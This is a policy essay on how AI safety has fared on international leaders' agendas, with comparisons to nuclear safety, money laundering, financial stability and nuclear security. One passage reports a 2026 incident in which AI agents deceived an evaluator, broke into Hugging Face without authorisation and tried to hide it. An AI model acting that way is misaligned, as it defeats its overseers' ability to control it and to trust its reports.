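According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, provides the secretariat. Mila, a research institute in Quebec, helps run it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, lists eight secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila. This small team has kept to a yearly schedule and issued updates in between.

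The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The summit's declaration does not contain the word "safety", so it does not name the report. The report's production evidently doesn't depend on leaders' praise, but it depends heavily on the United Kingdom's government, and the Bletchley Declaration doesn't oblige any other country to take over if the United Kingdom withdraws.

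### The network that dropped "safety"

On 21 November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The nine countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network built on the statement about safety science that leaders had annexed to the Seoul Declaration. In their mission statement (2024), the members said they planned to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

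A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents testing as a source of public trust, which it calls "vital to AI adoption". The United Kingdom became coordinator, but the announcement mentions no budget.

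The members did not stop working. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, beside a machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance is for outside organisations that test AI systems, and covers four subjects:

- how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
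- how to make results from different tests comparable
- how to draw out everything a model can do, so that a poor prompt does not hide a dangerous ability
- how to keep records and find errors

Individual members also published papers. Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that testers should be open about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. The French institute discussed what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short.

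These subjects are clearly relevant to serious harm, so the new name makes the network look less concerned with safety than it is. But the four subjects in the guidance do not include how much risk is too much. Testers can use the guidance to show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not to decide whether the developer should release the model.

In 2026 the G7's ministers returned to cooperation between AI institutes, which the leaders had left out at Kananaskis. According to Digital Watch, the ministers planned discussions under the French presidency that would include members of the institutes' renamed network.

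### The Seoul company pledge

No government or international body took responsibility for checking whether companies kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fulfilled the most visible part of the pledge by publishing safety frameworks, but a published framework does not show that a company follows it.

The Hiroshima reports partly substitute for monitoring. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Seoul pledge and have reported to the OECD at least once. Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai also signed but do not appear on the OECD's list of reporting companies. The OECD only publishes what companies write about their risk management, and does not judge whether they kept the pledge's central promise to hold a model back when they should.

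In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends partly on the thresholds it had set for itself, because without common thresholds each company judges its own conduct.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The UN set up the panel in 2025 with 40 members and a mandate to report every year, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel.

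The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first dialogue. The report covers seven areas, from science and the economy to security and child safety. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

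Between annual reports, the panel can write briefs on urgent subjects. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports that the experts found OpenAI's agents had worked together over several days to deceive an evaluator and gain access they wanted. The agents described their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning and tried to hide them.

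Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the UN panel defined loss of control as a practical condition in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The panel doubted that stopping one attack meant people could reliably control AI agents. It wanted safeguards for the systems around a model as well as the model.

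The panel's brief came out just as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, two months before APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen. APEC's leaders still did not name AI among the digital dangers in their Outlook. They could have read the brief before they met, so a lack of expert advice is a poor explanation for the omission.

Leaders have cited the UN's work selectively. The Paris summit backed the UN panel and dialogue. Four months later, the G7 leaders at Kananaskis also cited the Global Digital Compact, but in a promise to close digital divides, according to Kirton's list of commitments.

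### How researchers score compliance

The G7 Research Group checks whether governments carry out what their leaders promised. Its volunteers choose about 20 commitments from each summit and look for relevant actions in public documents and news reports. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) explains the scale, which gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment.

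Adding one to an average score, dividing by two and multiplying by 100 turns it into a percentage. A score of +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%. For the AI commitment from the 2024 summit, seven members received +1 and France received 0. The average is about +0.88, which converts to 94%.

A score of 94% doesn't mean that governments carried out 94% of the promised work. A score of 50% could mean that every member did some of the work, or that half of them did all of it and the other half did none.

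Scores also depend on when researchers stop counting. The average score for the six digital commitments assessed from the Kananaskis summit rose from 83% in December 2025 to 91% by June 2026, as members had more time to act.

### Is the figure for AI 92% or 74%?

The group has published two different averages. In December 2025 Kirton gave G7 members 92% for their AI commitments since 2018, compared with an average of 78% for all subjects and years. In June 2026 Kirton gave them 74% for their "pioneering commitments" on AI and quantum technology.

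The 92% is the average of four scores: 75% for Charlevoix, 100% for Biarritz, 94% for Cornwall and 100% for Hiroshima. The 74% almost certainly comes from Scott, in *G7 France*. She gives that average for 22 commitments on digital subjects. She and Kirton both put the United States at 76%, which suggests they used the same data. Scott's category includes information technology and digitalisation as well as AI and quantum technology, and it goes back to 2000, long before the first AI commitment.

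The two figures therefore cover different sets of promises, and Kirton seems to have applied the figure for the broader set to AI by mistake. The choice of set matters, since the 2019 summit's AI commitment scored 100% but Scott gives 72% for digital subjects that year.

The 74% may be wrong even for the broader set. Scott reports that no year scored below 72% and that the six commitments from 2025 averaged 83%. If those six are among her 22, the other 16 must have averaged about 71%, which is below her lowest yearly score. The members' scores on the same page average 77%, not 74%.

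The 92% is the better figure for AI, but it was already incomplete when Kirton published it. He left 2024 blank, although Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) had scored that year's AI commitment at 94% six months earlier in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. With that commitment and the two AI commitments later scored for 2025, the average is 91% across seven commitments.

### What the researchers tested

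Most of the tested promises on AI concern something other than safety, so a high score for AI is weak evidence about AI safety. The table lists all seven tested promises from the G7 and one from the G20.

| Summit | Commitment tested | Score | Does it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Retraining and workforce development | 75% | No |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Exploring ways to advance work on AI | 100% | No |
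| Cornwall, 2021 | Rallying partners around human-centred AI | 94% | No |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Ordering ministers to start talks on generative AI | 100% | Partly |
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promoting cooperation and talks on AI governance | 100% | Partly |
| Apulia, 2024 | Inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% | No |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Investing in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | No |
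| Kananaskis, 2025 | Using AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | No |

To earn full marks (+1) on the Apulia commitment, a government needed at least four "strong actions". Rudolph and MacKellar's examples include supporting AI-related job openings, working with universities and putting AI into school curriculums. Regulation to protect workers also counts, but a government could receive +1 without testing any models or doing anything about misuse.

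The researchers could have chosen a more relevant commitment from Apulia, the promise of coordination between AI institutes. Most G7 members helped launch the network in San Francisco five months later, so the researchers would have had something concrete to assess. They had fewer relevant options from Kananaskis because the leaders made hardly any commitments on safety there.

The G20 result is even less informative. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks (+1) to all 20 members it assessed. Leaders had promised to work together to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI", partly to reduce risks. A member received +1 for taking some action on each, and even a verbal affirmation could count as promoting cooperation.

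Argentina's record shows how little a member had to do to earn credit. The evidence includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility, a regional conference on digital sovereignty, and a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. When one resolution can count in favour of almost every member, readers can't use the score to tell active governments from passive ones.

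Even a well-chosen test would not show whether a summit caused what governments did afterward, because the researchers also count things governments would have done anyway. Kirton concludes from the high average that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The scores are consistent with that, but they would also be high if leaders mostly promised what their governments already planned to do.

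### Does silence mean that the work has moved?

One defence of short communiqués is that leaders need not keep repeating an instruction once officials are carrying it out. Model testing is technical, and a president can add little to a guide on benchmarks. On this view, leaving out a paragraph on AI safety could be a sign of success, because the subject has become routine.

Some evidence supports this argument. The Hiroshima framework collected more reports in 2026, when the leaders ignored it, than in 2025, when they promised to publicise it. The network of institutes completed its first guidance a month after Evian. The leaders' texts alone would suggest that the G7 had given up on both.

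Delegation also worked when leaders gave a clear order on another subject. Ministers delivered the Kananaskis workplan on AI and energy on time, with 21 commitments by Kirton's count. The Evian leaders' silence may mean only that they had nothing to add to that plan, not that they had lost interest.

There is little evidence of lost funding to support the opposing argument, which is that bodies without leaders' support gradually lose money and authority. None of the four public bodies has closed or stopped publishing, although the French institute's paper on limited resources suggests that testers do not have everything they need. National governments and international organisations fund the bodies and can keep paying whatever a communiqué contains.

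The evidence on mandates is stronger. In two cases, the technical work moved in the same direction as the leaders' texts. The institutes removed "safety" from the network's name six months after the leaders shifted their focus to AI adoption at Kananaskis. The OECD revised a reporting system for developers of the most advanced AI so that it suited small firms, much as the leaders had wanted.

That doesn't prove the leaders caused the change. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, so the network may have followed its members' policies rather than a G7 statement. The OECD could also have wanted more participants for its own reasons, since a transparency scheme with 19 reports is of limited use.

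A simple test is whether a named body took over the same subject and still reports on it. The network passes, although its new name hides the subject. The Hiroshima framework partly passes because the largest developers still report, but the questions are now meant for a much wider group. The Seoul pledge fails because no public body took it over, so its absence from later texts means that nobody with public authority is following it.

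The UN panel depends least on summit leaders. The UN's members require it to report every year, so a G7 or G20 host can't end that duty by leaving the panel out of a communiqué. The network and the International AI Safety Report have no comparable protection.

Technical bodies also need governments to act on what they find. The network can explain how to test an agent, and the UN panel can warn that people may not be able to stop one, but neither can order a company to delay a release or commit countries to a common limit. If leaders leave AI safety out of their communiqués, these bodies can keep publishing, but no one has to respond.

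## How other issues stayed on leaders' agendas or left them

In July 1989 the G7 leaders asked for one report on money laundering, due the following April. The group that wrote it still exists, with a permanent staff in Paris and a ministers' meeting planned for 2028. Leaders held four summits on nuclear terrorism between 2010 and 2016, with far more publicity, and then stopped. These older issues have records of 16 to 40 years, but AI safety is too recent for anyone to know which path it will follow.

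### Informal by choice

In *Organization without Delegation* (2013), the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal explained why governments create groups like the G7, which they call informal intergovernmental organisations. Such a group has a stated shared purpose, clearly defined members and regular meetings, but no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. In a dataset published in 2021, Vabulas and Snidal identified more than 200 of them.

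The 2013 article argues that governments choose informal groups over treaty organisations when they value flexibility over firm commitments and close control over delegation to officials. An informal group is also quick to set up and can keep sensitive information among its members. A treaty organisation takes more effort to create but handles routine work more efficiently over time. The article supports this argument with examples and does not test how long a subject survives on a group's agenda. Still, it implies that informal groups lose track of past promises partly by design, because their members gave up a staff that would keep track of them in return for control.

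John Kirton and his colleagues study the narrower question of whether members do what their leaders promised. In *Making G8 Leaders Deliver* (2007), Kirton, Nikolai Roudev and Laura Sunderland examined each member's compliance with the G8's health commitments from 1996 to 2006. They advised leaders to define their promises better, set one-year deadlines, seek the support of the World Health Organization and create a body for health ministers. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* also favours ministers' meetings on the subject of a promise.

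These findings suggest what to look for in older cases, but compliance doesn't show that an issue stayed on the agenda, since a government can keep a promise that leaders never mention again. Leaders may also set deadlines mainly for work they already expect to finish, in which case their enthusiasm, rather than the deadline, would explain the compliance.

### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Nine days later the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, issued their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). They urged the Soviet Union to provide the information it had withheld, and backed the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for civil nuclear power. They also wanted a convention, "with the least possible delay", that would oblige countries to report nuclear emergencies.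 This counts as "a section of its own" on the four-step scale, because the leaders described the convention and named the IAEA as the agency to build on, but set no date.

Japan, the host, joined West Germany and Italy in pressing for nuclear safety to be a major topic, while the American secretary of state, George Shultz, did not want the accident to dominate the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986). But diplomatic records released three decades later show that Japan had the words "radiation" and "concerns" removed from a draft, The Japan Times (2017) reported. The leaders left both words out of the final statement, softening their account of the danger, but still asked for a convention.

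Leaders quickly got a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The day after they issued their statement on Chernobyl, Japan had the IAEA send it to every member state, according to the IAEA's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). On 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification and a companion convention on emergency assistance. The notification convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The IAEA explains that if an accident could send a significant release of radioactive material across a border, the country concerned must report the accident's time, place and nature.

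The G7 leaders probably sped this work up rather than started it. The IAEA already had guidelines to build on, and the Soviet Union had agreed to talks with the agency before the leaders issued their statement. The choice of the IAEA also mattered because the Soviet Union belonged to it but not to the G7, so a G7 agreement could not have bound the country where the accident happened.

By the 1990 Houston summit, the G7 leaders' coverage of nuclear safety had shrunk to one sentence in a paragraph on energy. The leaders asked countries to "continue efforts" towards the highest standards. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and responsibility for its ageing reactors passed to new and much poorer states.

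At their Munich summit, the G7 leaders devoted seven paragraphs to these reactors (G7, 1992). They offered a programme to improve operating practices, make technical repairs and strengthen regulators, and supported a fund for urgent work that bilateral aid did not cover. They also promised to review progress at their next summit. The issue thus reached the fourth step six years after the accident. The leaders gave nuclear safety their most detailed treatment when they faced a new problem, after a summit at which they had barely mentioned the old one.

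Two years after Munich, the G7 leaders (1994) welcomed the programme's progress and called the closure of Chernobyl "an urgent priority". In April 1996 they and Russia held a separate summit in Moscow, where the G7's *Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996) gave safety "absolute priority" in the use of nuclear energy. The leaders had also wanted a convention on the safety of nuclear plants, and governments adopted one in June 1994. Its members must submit reports for each other to review. The convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, but had only 16 by March 1996, according to the G7's *Nuclear Safety* (1996).

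The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends to former communist countries, managed the money through a fund it set up in 1993 "at the behest of the G7". The fund paid for improvements at nuclear plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*. A second fund, for the shelter over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor, followed at the 1997 Denver summit, according to the EBRD's *Chernobyl Shelter Fund*. The EBRD lists 44 countries and the European Commission as contributors. The shelter fund lasted almost 24 years, according to World Nuclear News' *EBRD concludes Chernobyl Shelter Fund after almost 24 years*.

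Leaders took up Chernobyl again after a drone damaged the new shelter in February 2025. The IAEA concluded that the structure had "lost its primary safety functions", as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. and G-7 Commit to Secure Chernobyl* (2026). G7 leaders promised in February 2026 to help the EBRD raise money for repairs, and the European Union announced €75 million during the Evian summit, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). The EBRD had estimated that emergency work alone could cost more than €100 million. It already had a fund for donations, created in 2020, so the leaders did not have to design a new mechanism.

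### Money laundering: a report that became an institution

The task force on money laundering began as the last item in a list of eight measures against drugs. At their Paris summit in July 1989, G7 leaders agreed to convene a group from their own and other interested countries. The group would assess how well governments were keeping drug money out of banks and propose further measures. France would call the first meeting, and the group would complete its report by April 1990.

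According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, experts from 15 countries contributed to the report, which the British government published on 19 April 1990. In July the leaders at the Houston summit committed their countries to carrying out all its recommendations. They also reconvened the group for a second year and wanted another report before their next summit. Each report gave the leaders a reason to return to the subject and something specific to approve.

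At their London summit, the G7 leaders (1991) supported a process in which members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would evaluate one another. They also endorsed FATF's proposal to continue with a secretariat supplied by the OECD, which gave it staff whose jobs did not depend on the next communiqué.

At Houston the same leaders ordered a task force "similar" to FATF on the chemicals that criminals use to make drugs, with a report due within a year. The task force delivered its report, and leaders at the London summit endorsed its measures. But they left its "institutional future" to a meeting the following March, and it did not lead to a permanent organisation like FATF.

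These two groups are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the G7's records. Both had the same sponsors, a one-year deadline and a report that leaders welcomed, but only one got a secretariat. The comparison is imperfect because a 1988 United Nations convention already covered the diversion of chemicals. Leaders may have seen no need for a second permanent body, and the chemicals work could continue elsewhere.

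FATF was formally temporary for three decades, until its ministers made its mandate open-ended from 2020 in the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019). At the time, it had 36 member jurisdictions and two regional organisations. The mandate creates no legal obligations, so FATF remains legally informal, but it has a budget and an office at the OECD, meets at least three times a year and publishes reviews of its members. In a speech FATF published before the change, the speaker proposed that ministers meet every four years, but they chose to meet every two.

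Leaders can still give the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) new work. It created the first global standard for virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, after the G20 expressed concern, according to the OECD's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). FATF has also survived a serious conflict between members, having suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, as its ministers recalled in their *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024). At their April 2026 meeting, the ministers discussed criminals' misuse of AI as part of the growing threat from fraud, according to their *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026).

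### Financial stability: an old forum with a larger job

In April 2009, during the worst financial crisis in decades, the G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board. It replaced an existing forum and expanded the membership to include all the G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission, according to the G20's *London Summit* (2009). Because the forum already did this work, the leaders did not have to recruit a staff or persuade central banks to start talking to one another.

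The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) sets out the leaders' instructions to the Financial Stability Board. The board was to look for weaknesses in the financial system, monitor how members applied standards, and carry out early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members agreed to periodic peer reviews. The leaders asked the board and the IMF to report to the next meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. They also published a progress report on each of the 47 actions they had promised at their previous summit.

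The G20 followed up within months. In the *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* (2009), issued on 5 September, finance ministers noted that the Financial Stability Board had expanded its mandate and membership. Later that month, G20 leaders met in Pittsburgh and welcomed the board's efforts to monitor reform (G20, 2009). By then the board had a chair, a steering committee, a plenary of members and offices in Basel, Switzerland (Financial Stability Board, 2009).

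The reports went to finance ministers first, so leaders could stop discussing bank regulation without ending the G20's work on it. In 2026 the board's chair was still reporting to those ministers, and warned them about cyberattacks that use AI. National institutions also helped the work continue, because every member has a central bank, a finance ministry and supervisors who work on financial stability every day, whether or not leaders mention it. Few governments have an equivalent staff for AI safety.

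The size of the financial crisis could explain all of this, even if institutional design played no part. Banks had failed, governments had paid for rescues, and leaders had a strong motive to prevent a repeat. No AI accident has yet cost governments a comparable amount.

### Nuclear security: what happens when the summits stop

Nuclear security means keeping dangerous material away from thieves and terrorists, while nuclear safety means preventing accidents. President Obama proposed a summit on nuclear security in 2009 and hosted 47 countries in Washington in 2010. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

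The first nuclear security summit set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Sherpas prepared each meeting, and leaders brought national pledges, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium. Smaller groups of countries could sign joint promises that the rest did not support. Regular meetings gave governments a deadline for having something to announce, and each of the first three summits had another country ready to host the next one.

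At the fourth Nuclear Security Summit, in 2016, the leaders announced that the process was ending in its existing format. Russia had refused to attend, and Obama was in his last year in office. The leaders adopted action plans for five organisations and partnerships, including the IAEA, the United Nations and Interpol, and about 40 countries agreed to keep their officials in contact.

Some of the work continued at the IAEA, which held ministers' conferences on nuclear security in 2016, 2020 and 2024. In 2024 the ministers failed to agree on a declaration, and the two co-presidents issued a statement instead. The IAEA includes Russia, Iran and many countries that never attended the summits, so consensus is harder to reach there.

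Progress also slowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2020. It also found in its 2020 index that countries' security measures were improving more slowly than before. The end of the summits is a plausible cause. Another is that countries with small stocks and little use for them had already given them up, which left the harder cases.

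This precedent is closer to the AI summits than the other three are, since both series brought together a self-selected group of countries to address a single subject. But the nuclear series had one large advantage in that its participants agreed on what they wanted to prevent and never renamed the goal.

### Seven features to look for

The older cases and the research suggest seven features that might keep an issue alive:

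- A standing secretariat. FATF got one from the OECD and the Financial Stability Board has one in Basel. The nuclear security summits relied on officials from the host country.
- A deadline with a report to leaders. FATF's first report was due before the next summit, and the Munich leaders promised to review their reactor programme after a year.
- A regular ministers' meeting. FATF's ministers meet every two years, and G20 finance ministers meet more often.
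- A named next host. The nuclear security summits had one until 2016.
- An existing organisation as home. The IAEA, the OECD and the EBRD all took on work that leaders would otherwise have had to organise themselves.
- Matching national agencies. Central banks, finance ministries and nuclear regulators could carry out what leaders agreed.
- Support from the most powerful members. The United States supported all four efforts, though sometimes reluctantly.

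Naming the next host seems the weakest of these ways to keep an issue on the agenda. It guarantees a meeting but makes nobody responsible for keeping track of what happened at the last one. G7 and BRICS members always know who will host next, but hosts have still dropped subjects. Naming a host matters more for a series with no fixed rotation, which ends if nobody agrees to hold the next meeting.

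The table scores the AI efforts on each feature as of late November 2026. "Partly" means that a feature has lapsed, applies to only some members, or belongs to a related body.

| Feature | Hiroshima process | AI summit series | BRICS statement | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing secretariat | Partly: OECD staff run the reporting framework only | No: each host organises its own summit | No: BRICS has none | Yes: UN staff support both |
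| Deadline with a report to leaders | Partly: deadlines in 2023, none since | Partly: a yearly scientific report, but no duty to respond | No: leaders promised to "implement" it by no date | Partly: a yearly report, to a dialogue rather than a leaders' summit |
| Regular ministers' meeting | Partly: digital ministers still discuss it, if the host convenes them | No: ministers have no separate schedule | Partly: ministers reaffirmed it in 2026 | Yes: governments meet every year |
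| Named next host | Yes: the presidency rotates in a known order | Yes: Switzerland in 2027, the United Arab Emirates in 2028 | Yes: members take turns as chair | Yes: New York, May 2027 |
| Existing organisation as home | Yes: the OECD | No: the series belongs to no organisation | No: leaders assigned it to none | Yes: the United Nations |
| Matching national agencies | Partly: several members have AI institutes, but these do not check the reports | Partly: nine countries and the European Commission belong to the testing network | No: each country applies its own rules | No: the 40 panel members are individual experts |
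| Support from the most powerful members | Partly: the United States joined in 2023, but leaders left it out in 2026 | Partly: the United States and China endorsed a text that omits safety | Partly: China and India support it, but the United States is outside | Partly: Trump opposes global rules on AI |

If each "yes" is worth two points and each "partly" one, the UN bodies score 10 out of 14, the Hiroshima process 9, the AI summits 5 and the BRICS statement 4. The one-point difference at the top means little, since a stricter reader could remove it by changing one score. The top two lead the others by at least four points, which is too much for one changed score to remove.

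A body with a high score is likely to keep working, but leaders may not mention it and its work may not stay focused on serious harm. The OECD still hosts the Hiroshima process, although the G7 leaders no longer mention it and its reporting framework now caters more to small firms.

The nuclear security summits show another weakness of the total. Scored as they stood in 2014, they would get full marks for deadlines, a next host, national agencies and powerful support, and one point for the IAEA as a partial home. Their total would be 9, the same as the Hiroshima process, yet they ended two years later. They had no secretariat or regular ministers' meeting of their own, and the AI summits don't have these either. FATF and the Financial Stability Board had both, which suggests that these two features deserve more weight than the rest.

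### How much the older cases can support

Four issues are too few to test seven features. The features also tend to occur together, because an organisation such as the OECD comes with a secretariat, a budget and a calendar. The Financial Stability Board had almost all the features from the start, so nobody can tell which ones it needed.

Success may also have produced some of the features. FATF had no permanent secretariat when it wrote the report that impressed the leaders. The leaders supported a secretariat two years after FATF's creation, when they already wanted it to continue. A government that gave a new AI body a secretariat from the start would be copying a result of FATF's success, and might not get the same effect.

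The choice of cases is also biased towards bodies that still publish documents, such as FATF and the Financial Stability Board, because they are easy to find. A working group that met twice in 1994 may have left no trace. Including the chemicals task force partly corrects this, but there must be others like it. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) suggests what a fuller list might show. Of the international economic organisations she studied, she classed only about half as fully alive and well over a third as "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. Those organisations generally had more formal structures than the G7, so having a secretariat does not guarantee useful work.

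A harder objection is that the interests of powerful states may explain all seven features. On this view, governments gave FATF staff and funding because they wanted to stop drug money, and would have found another way if the OECD had refused. The speech on FATF's mandate gives this view some support, since the speaker attributes FATF's success to national efforts and domestic policies.

The reactor fund only partly fits that explanation. The United States and Japan were sceptical of a shared fund and made small initial contributions, according to Time's *Money for Red Nukes*. Germany and France, the G7 members most exposed to fallout from an accident in Eastern Europe, were to provide $61 million of the first $75 million. Britain had contributed £8.25 million by April 1993, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

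The United States held back money, and European diplomats told The Independent that the Americans had also worded the Munich communiqué to dilute the EBRD's control of the fund, partly because American companies wanted the contracts. The EBRD still ended up managing the fund, and the work continued for decades. It probably needed the consent of the United States, the strongest member, but could proceed without American enthusiasm because countries with a direct stake in the problem were willing to pay.

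AI safety may depend more on American cooperation than reactor safety did. France could help repair a Bulgarian reactor without American leadership, but it cannot inspect an American model unless the company or its government cooperates. A coalition of willing states can pay for tests, reports and a secretariat, but it can do less if the country that hosts the main developers refuses access.

Another risk is choosing features to suit outcomes that are already known. A fairer study would list every working group that leaders created over, say, 20 years, score each one as it stood when it was created, and only then find out what became of it. It would include the failures and show whether a secretariat helps when leaders had no special enthusiasm for the subject.

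At the Evian summit, leaders asked for regular meetings and set a deadline on children's safety online, but they set no deadline on frontier AI. As with the two task forces of 1990, the same sponsors gave different instructions, which allows a small test that can be followed as it happens. If only the work on children returns to the leaders in 2027, that will suggest that a deadline and regular meetings help keep an issue on the agenda, although child protection is also easier for a new host to support.
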